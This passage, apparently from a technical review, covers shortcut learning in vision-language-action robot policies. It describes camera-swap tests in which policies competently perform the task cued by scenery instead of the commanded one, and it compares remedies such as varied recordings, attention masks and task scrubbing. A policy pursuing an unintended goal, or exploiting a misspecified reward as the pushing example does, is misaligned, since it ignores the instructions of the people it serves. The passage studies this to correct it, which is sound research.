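It may also reflect how researchers score their trials. A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that crashes from one that drives smoothly to the wrong place. When Ding and colleagues swapped the colours of the cubes, the drop in return didn't show whether their simulated arm fumbled or skilfully did something else. To detect a wrong goal, researchers would have to move the target, keep the physics the same, and record where the robot went. The most promising candidates are robots that follow written instructions,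 because some of these robots competently perform a task other than the one requested.

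## Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A *vision-language-action policy* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned to relate pictures to text, and training it on recordings of robots doing tasks.

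Most of this training is imitation. The network learns to predict a recorded robot's next movement from an image and an instruction. It doesn't act during this training or earn a reward for finishing a task. It can therefore learn a shortcut before reinforcement learning begins. If every recording of one task comes from the left camera and every recording of another comes from the right camera, the view predicts the correct movement as well as the instruction does, and the network can ignore the instruction.

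*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently made the movements for picking up a Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

### How a collection of recordings ties a task to a view

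Open X-Embodiment combines datasets recorded by different groups, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of these datasets. Most contain fewer than ten distinct instructions, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one dataset. The images within each dataset also vary far less than those in the collections used to train vision models.

To see why this matters, let u be the task and v the camera view. The entropy H measures variety in bits, so four equally common tasks have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) measures how much the view reveals about the task. Xing and colleagues scale it to lie between 0 and 1:

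2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Suppose two equally large datasets share no tasks and no views, and task and view are unrelated within each. The scaled value is then

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of task and view in both datasets. With one task and one view per dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the view reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views per dataset, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The view still shows which dataset an episode came from, but that only narrows the task down to four.

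Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit for datasets that overlap, but it is too optimistic because it falls to zero when the datasets share all their tasks and views. Suppose two datasets of equal size both contain tasks A and B and views A and B, and task and view are independent within each dataset. Task A and view A each appear in 90% of episodes in the first dataset and 10% in the second. The formula gives zero, but 82% of all episodes with view A show task A, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The datasets also need to contain the tasks and views in similar proportions.

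Xing and colleagues suggest that when images and instructions both predict the movement, a network follows the images because they differ more between datasets than the instructions do. Networks tend to learn large, simple differences first. A calculation for a linear model supports this explanation, but they haven't established it for large policies.

### Swapping the view and the instruction

Xing and colleagues tested the explanation in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. Each half of the training data had its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera positions. They then paired each set of bowl positions with the other half's camera range, which is an intervention test on the view.

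When the views within each half were too similar, or the two halves were too far apart, the policies never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the ranges of views or bringing them closer together led to some successes. The policies stopped following the view before they began to complete the commanded task.

Adding more views made performance worse when each task had its own view. When the number of views rose from two to ten, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, fell to zero in the swapped test.

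The researchers saw the same failure on a real arm. They trained π0, a widely used policy already trained on large robot datasets, on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers asked for the snack bag but used the left camera, the arm tended to go for the tissue bag. People who watched videos of the trials gave a score of 1 for a clear attempt at the wrong task, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for an attempt at the commanded task. The average score was 0.6, and the arm followed the instruction in only 20% of trials with the cameras swapped.

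### Wrong goal or lost skill

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a policy attempts the task that the misleading cue suggests, to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing skill. The first three rows of the table come from LIBERO with widely separated camera views. The last row comes from a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. During training, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always appeared with the left target, and a green cup and a plain background with the right.

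| Policy | Success, familiar pairing | Success, swapped pairing | Attempted the cue's task, swapped pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA, simulated | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| π0, simulated | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5, simulated | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot | 100% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA, a smaller policy, mostly failed after the swap but never went for the wrong bowl position, so its problem was a lack of skill. SmolVLA-V1, a variant built on an older vision-language model, used the arm that matched the scenery in every swapped trial on the real robot.

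The real cases come close to meeting the two criteria for goal misgeneralization, which are that the robot is still competent and that its behaviour fits a specific unintended goal. The robot could do both tasks when the scenery matched, and its behaviour after the swap fits the goal of doing whatever usually goes with the scene. However, Gerigk and colleagues counted an attempt as soon as the gripper closed to grasp the cup, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how often the robot finished the wrong task.

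It is also unclear whether these policies pursued a goal or replayed a movement. Xing and colleagues' simulated test had only one bowl, so a policy that followed the view reached for a place where there was no bowl. That looks more like a memorized movement than an attempt to move a bowl. Their real arm did have a second bag to pick up, but the bags had hardly changed places during the demonstrations, so the arm may have learned to go to a spot on the table. Swapping the two bags would settle the question. If the arm still went for the tissue bag under the left camera, it would be pursuing the wrong object, but if it went to that bag's old spot, it would be repeating a movement.

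### Why the same recordings mislead some policies more than others

Gerigk and colleagues trained several policies on the same demonstrations and got very different results, so the data can't be the whole cause. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA generally made the policy more prone to the shortcut. A model's scores on general vision and language benchmarks didn't predict how prone the policy would be.

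To find out where the shortcut enters, they compared the network's internal activity in a swapped scene with its activity in the two familiar pairings. One familiar pairing has the same instruction as the swapped scene, and the other has the same visual cue. If d_task and d_cue are the distances to these two, and d is the distance between them, the *action margin* is

m = (d_task − d_cue) / d.

A positive margin m means the activity is closer to the pairing with the same cue. For example, if the activity is at a distance of 1 from that pairing and 3 from the other, and the pairings are 4 apart, m is 0.5. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera distance, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the rate of wrong-task attempts. Engineers can calculate it from recorded images without running the robot, but they have to suspect the cue first to set up the swap.

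The researchers then blocked one source of information at a time, layer by layer. In the early layers of all the policies they examined, images shifted the activity towards the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In policies prone to the shortcut, the instruction shifted it back only weakly or even shifted it further towards the cue.

### More varied recordings

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations that the training data lacks. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera views, and the real arm stopped going for the wrong bag. The new recordings never showed the snack bag from the left, so the arm had to apply what it had learned about the views to the old objects.

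The third object also brought extra demonstrations, which could explain some of the result, and nobody tried the same number from a single camera. A second experiment partly addresses this problem by using an image generator to show each existing demonstration as the other camera would have seen it. This added no new movements, but it reduced the average shortcut score from 0.6 to 0.15.

Another option is to remove harmful recordings. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, rank demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success.

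1. They run the trained policy and score each trial 1 for success and −1 for failure.
2. For every movement in a trial, they estimate how much each demonstration made that movement more likely.
3. They add up these influences, weighted by the trial's score, and average over the trials.
4. They drop the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

A demonstration that encouraged the movements in failed trials therefore ranks near the bottom. Agia and colleagues report that the method isolated spurious correlations in experiments on real robots without anyone naming the misleading feature. But the trials must include scenes in which the shortcut fails, or the demonstrations that taught it will look helpful. Some demonstrations must also break the correlation. In the two-bag data, each bag was recorded from only one camera view, so no selection of recordings could have separated the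 bag from the view.

### Edited videos and masks

When new recordings are too expensive, researchers can edit existing ones to vary the scenery. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the background or lighting in the first frame of a recording. A video generator then carries the change through the remaining frames and across all the cameras, using the outlines of the original video to keep the movement the same.

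More edited video doesn't always improve a policy. The researchers scored policies by combining their accuracy under familiar conditions with how closely their predicted movements matched recorded ones under changed conditions. The score was 56 with equal amounts of real and edited video, 60 with twice as much edited as real, 37 with three times as much, and 54 with four times as much. They interpret the drop at three times as a critical point where training becomes unstable, but the recovery at four times makes a simple threshold doubtful. Chance differences between training runs could produce a similar dip.

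A *mask* shows which parts of an image matter for the task. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses human annotations to train a small network to mask the robot and the relevant objects. Further training then penalizes the policy when its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, differs from the mask. The finished policy runs without masks.

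The overlap between attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar simulated scenes, but this is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, because training optimized almost exactly that overlap. When Gerigk and colleagues used a related penalty to discourage attention to images in general, π0 still attempted the cue's task in 68% of swapped trials. Success rates are better evidence, and Sun and colleagues reported improvements on all five real tasks, which included assembling furniture and folding cloth among unfamiliar objects.

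### Changing what training rewards the network for

Gerigk and colleagues' own remedy, *task scrubbing*, makes the visual cue harder to use. During training, a second network tries to identify the task from the policy's image features alone. The policy's visual part changes in whatever direction makes this guess worse, while the whole policy keeps learning to predict movements. The combined loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

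L = L_action + w · L_task,

except that the visual part receives the second term with its sign reversed. The weight w sets the strength of the scrubbing.

Scrubbing left the cue in place, and a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training. The researchers think the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more consistent guide to the task.

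In the simulated bowl task, scrubbing cut π0's wrong-task attempts from 99% to 0% and raised its success after the swap from 0% to 48%, while its success in familiar scenes fell very little. Scrubbing worked less well for π0.5. In one of three training runs, the model kept the shortcut and attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time, and average success in familiar scenes fell from 66% to 45%.

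These simulated results probably overstate how well the method works somewhat, because the researchers chose w partly by its success in swapped trials, which an engineer who doesn't know the cue can't do. On the real robot, however, they reused the weights from the simulated bowl task. The method also needs a task label for every recording, and they have tested it only with pairs of tasks.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train two networks to describe short video clips. The first learns to give a clip the same description when the view, background or lighting changes. The second learns to describe only those visual conditions, and a penalty discourages the two descriptions from sharing information. The policy then has to predict the first network's description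 of the next moments and use that prediction to choose a movement.

In the simulated swap test, Kim and colleagues found that predicting the future with an ordinary video network left success at zero and the shortcut score at 0.65. Predicting the separated descriptions raised success to 44% and cut the score to 0.06. On a real robot, a version that described the present instead of the future followed swapped commands about as well as the full method (83.3% against 80.2%). Separating the task from the scenery therefore seems to have removed the shortcut, and this did not require predicting the future.

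Their method also trains on altered images, so the extra variety alone might have explained its results. To check, they trained a policy on the same images with the ordinary objective. It did as well as the full method in the original simulated scenes (82.0% against 81.6%), but when cameras, lighting, backgrounds or sensor noise changed, it succeeded in only 38.2% of trials, compared with 69.1% for the full method.

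### Comparing the remedies on real robots

The table gives success on real robots in swapped or otherwise changed scenes. The rows come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Before | After | Wrong-task attempts counted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third object filmed from both cameras (Xing and colleagues) | 20% | 75% | yes |
| Generated camera views (Xing and colleagues) | 20% | 55% | yes |
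| Edited videos, π0 picking up a toy, new background (Tong and colleagues) | 5% | 85% | no |
| Attention masks, average of five tasks (Sun and colleagues) | 27% | 53% | no |
| Task scrubbing, SmolVLA-V1, cup colour and background (Gerigk and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | yes |
| Separated descriptions (Kim and colleagues) | 29.7% | 80.2% | yes |

Changing the training objective has the best evidence for stopping a robot from doing the wrong task. Both teams counted how often the robot attempted the wrong task, and Gerigk and colleagues got their improvement without changing the training recordings. However, they trained only one policy per condition for their real-robot result.

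The gains from edited videos and masks are large too, but those policies also improved in familiar scenes. In those scenes, success at picking up the toy rose from 40% to 70% with edited videos, and the average rose from 60% to 69% with masks. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from better general skill, and without a count of wrong-task attempts, nobody can tell how much came from relying less on a shortcut.

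Recording a linking object is the easiest remedy to understand and needs no change to the training method, but its support comes from one small experiment with ten trials per condition. The engineer must also know which feature to vary, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the specific cues used by policies trained on the full collection. Kim and colleagues' method has a similar limit because somebody has to choose which visual changes the policy should ignore, and a background that is irrelevant in one task can be important in another.

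### What reinforcement learning in simulation could add

None of these remedies used reinforcement learning. Developers can train a vision-language-action policy further by trial and error in a simulator, where doing the wrong task earns no reward. Whether this training removes a shortcut depends on the simulated scenes.

If the simulator pairs scenes with instructions as the recordings do, a policy that follows the scene earns as much reward as one that follows the instruction, so reinforcement learning gets no signal to correct the shortcut. Swapping the pairings in some episodes makes the shortcut earn less reward, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

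The policy must also succeed occasionally to learn from those episodes, and Gerigk and colleagues' unmodified π0 never succeeded in the swapped test. If every attempt earns zero reward, the policy has no better attempt to learn from. Even with a 1% chance of success, a batch of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the policies stopped following the view before they became able to complete the commanded task, and a reward for completion alone would not reinforce that first improvement. Developers may therefore need to weaken the shortcut during imitation, or reward partial progress, before trial and error can help much.

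Trial and error can also add shortcuts, because it lets the policy discover movements that are not in the recorded demonstrations. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), a policy reportedly learned to push objects that it had been shown how to grasp. If the task is only to get an object to a certain place, pushing is legitimate and may be simpler than grasping. The policy still pursues the commanded goal. If the designer wanted the object lifted, the reward was misspecified and should have required lifting.

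The risk with pushing is that it depends on friction between the object and the table for as long as the object slides. Comparing the pushing policy with the original grasping policy at several friction values, and then on a real arm, would show whether pushing's advantage came from the simulated contact. Pushing learned in simulation can transfer to a real arm, as Peng and colleagues showed with a puck.
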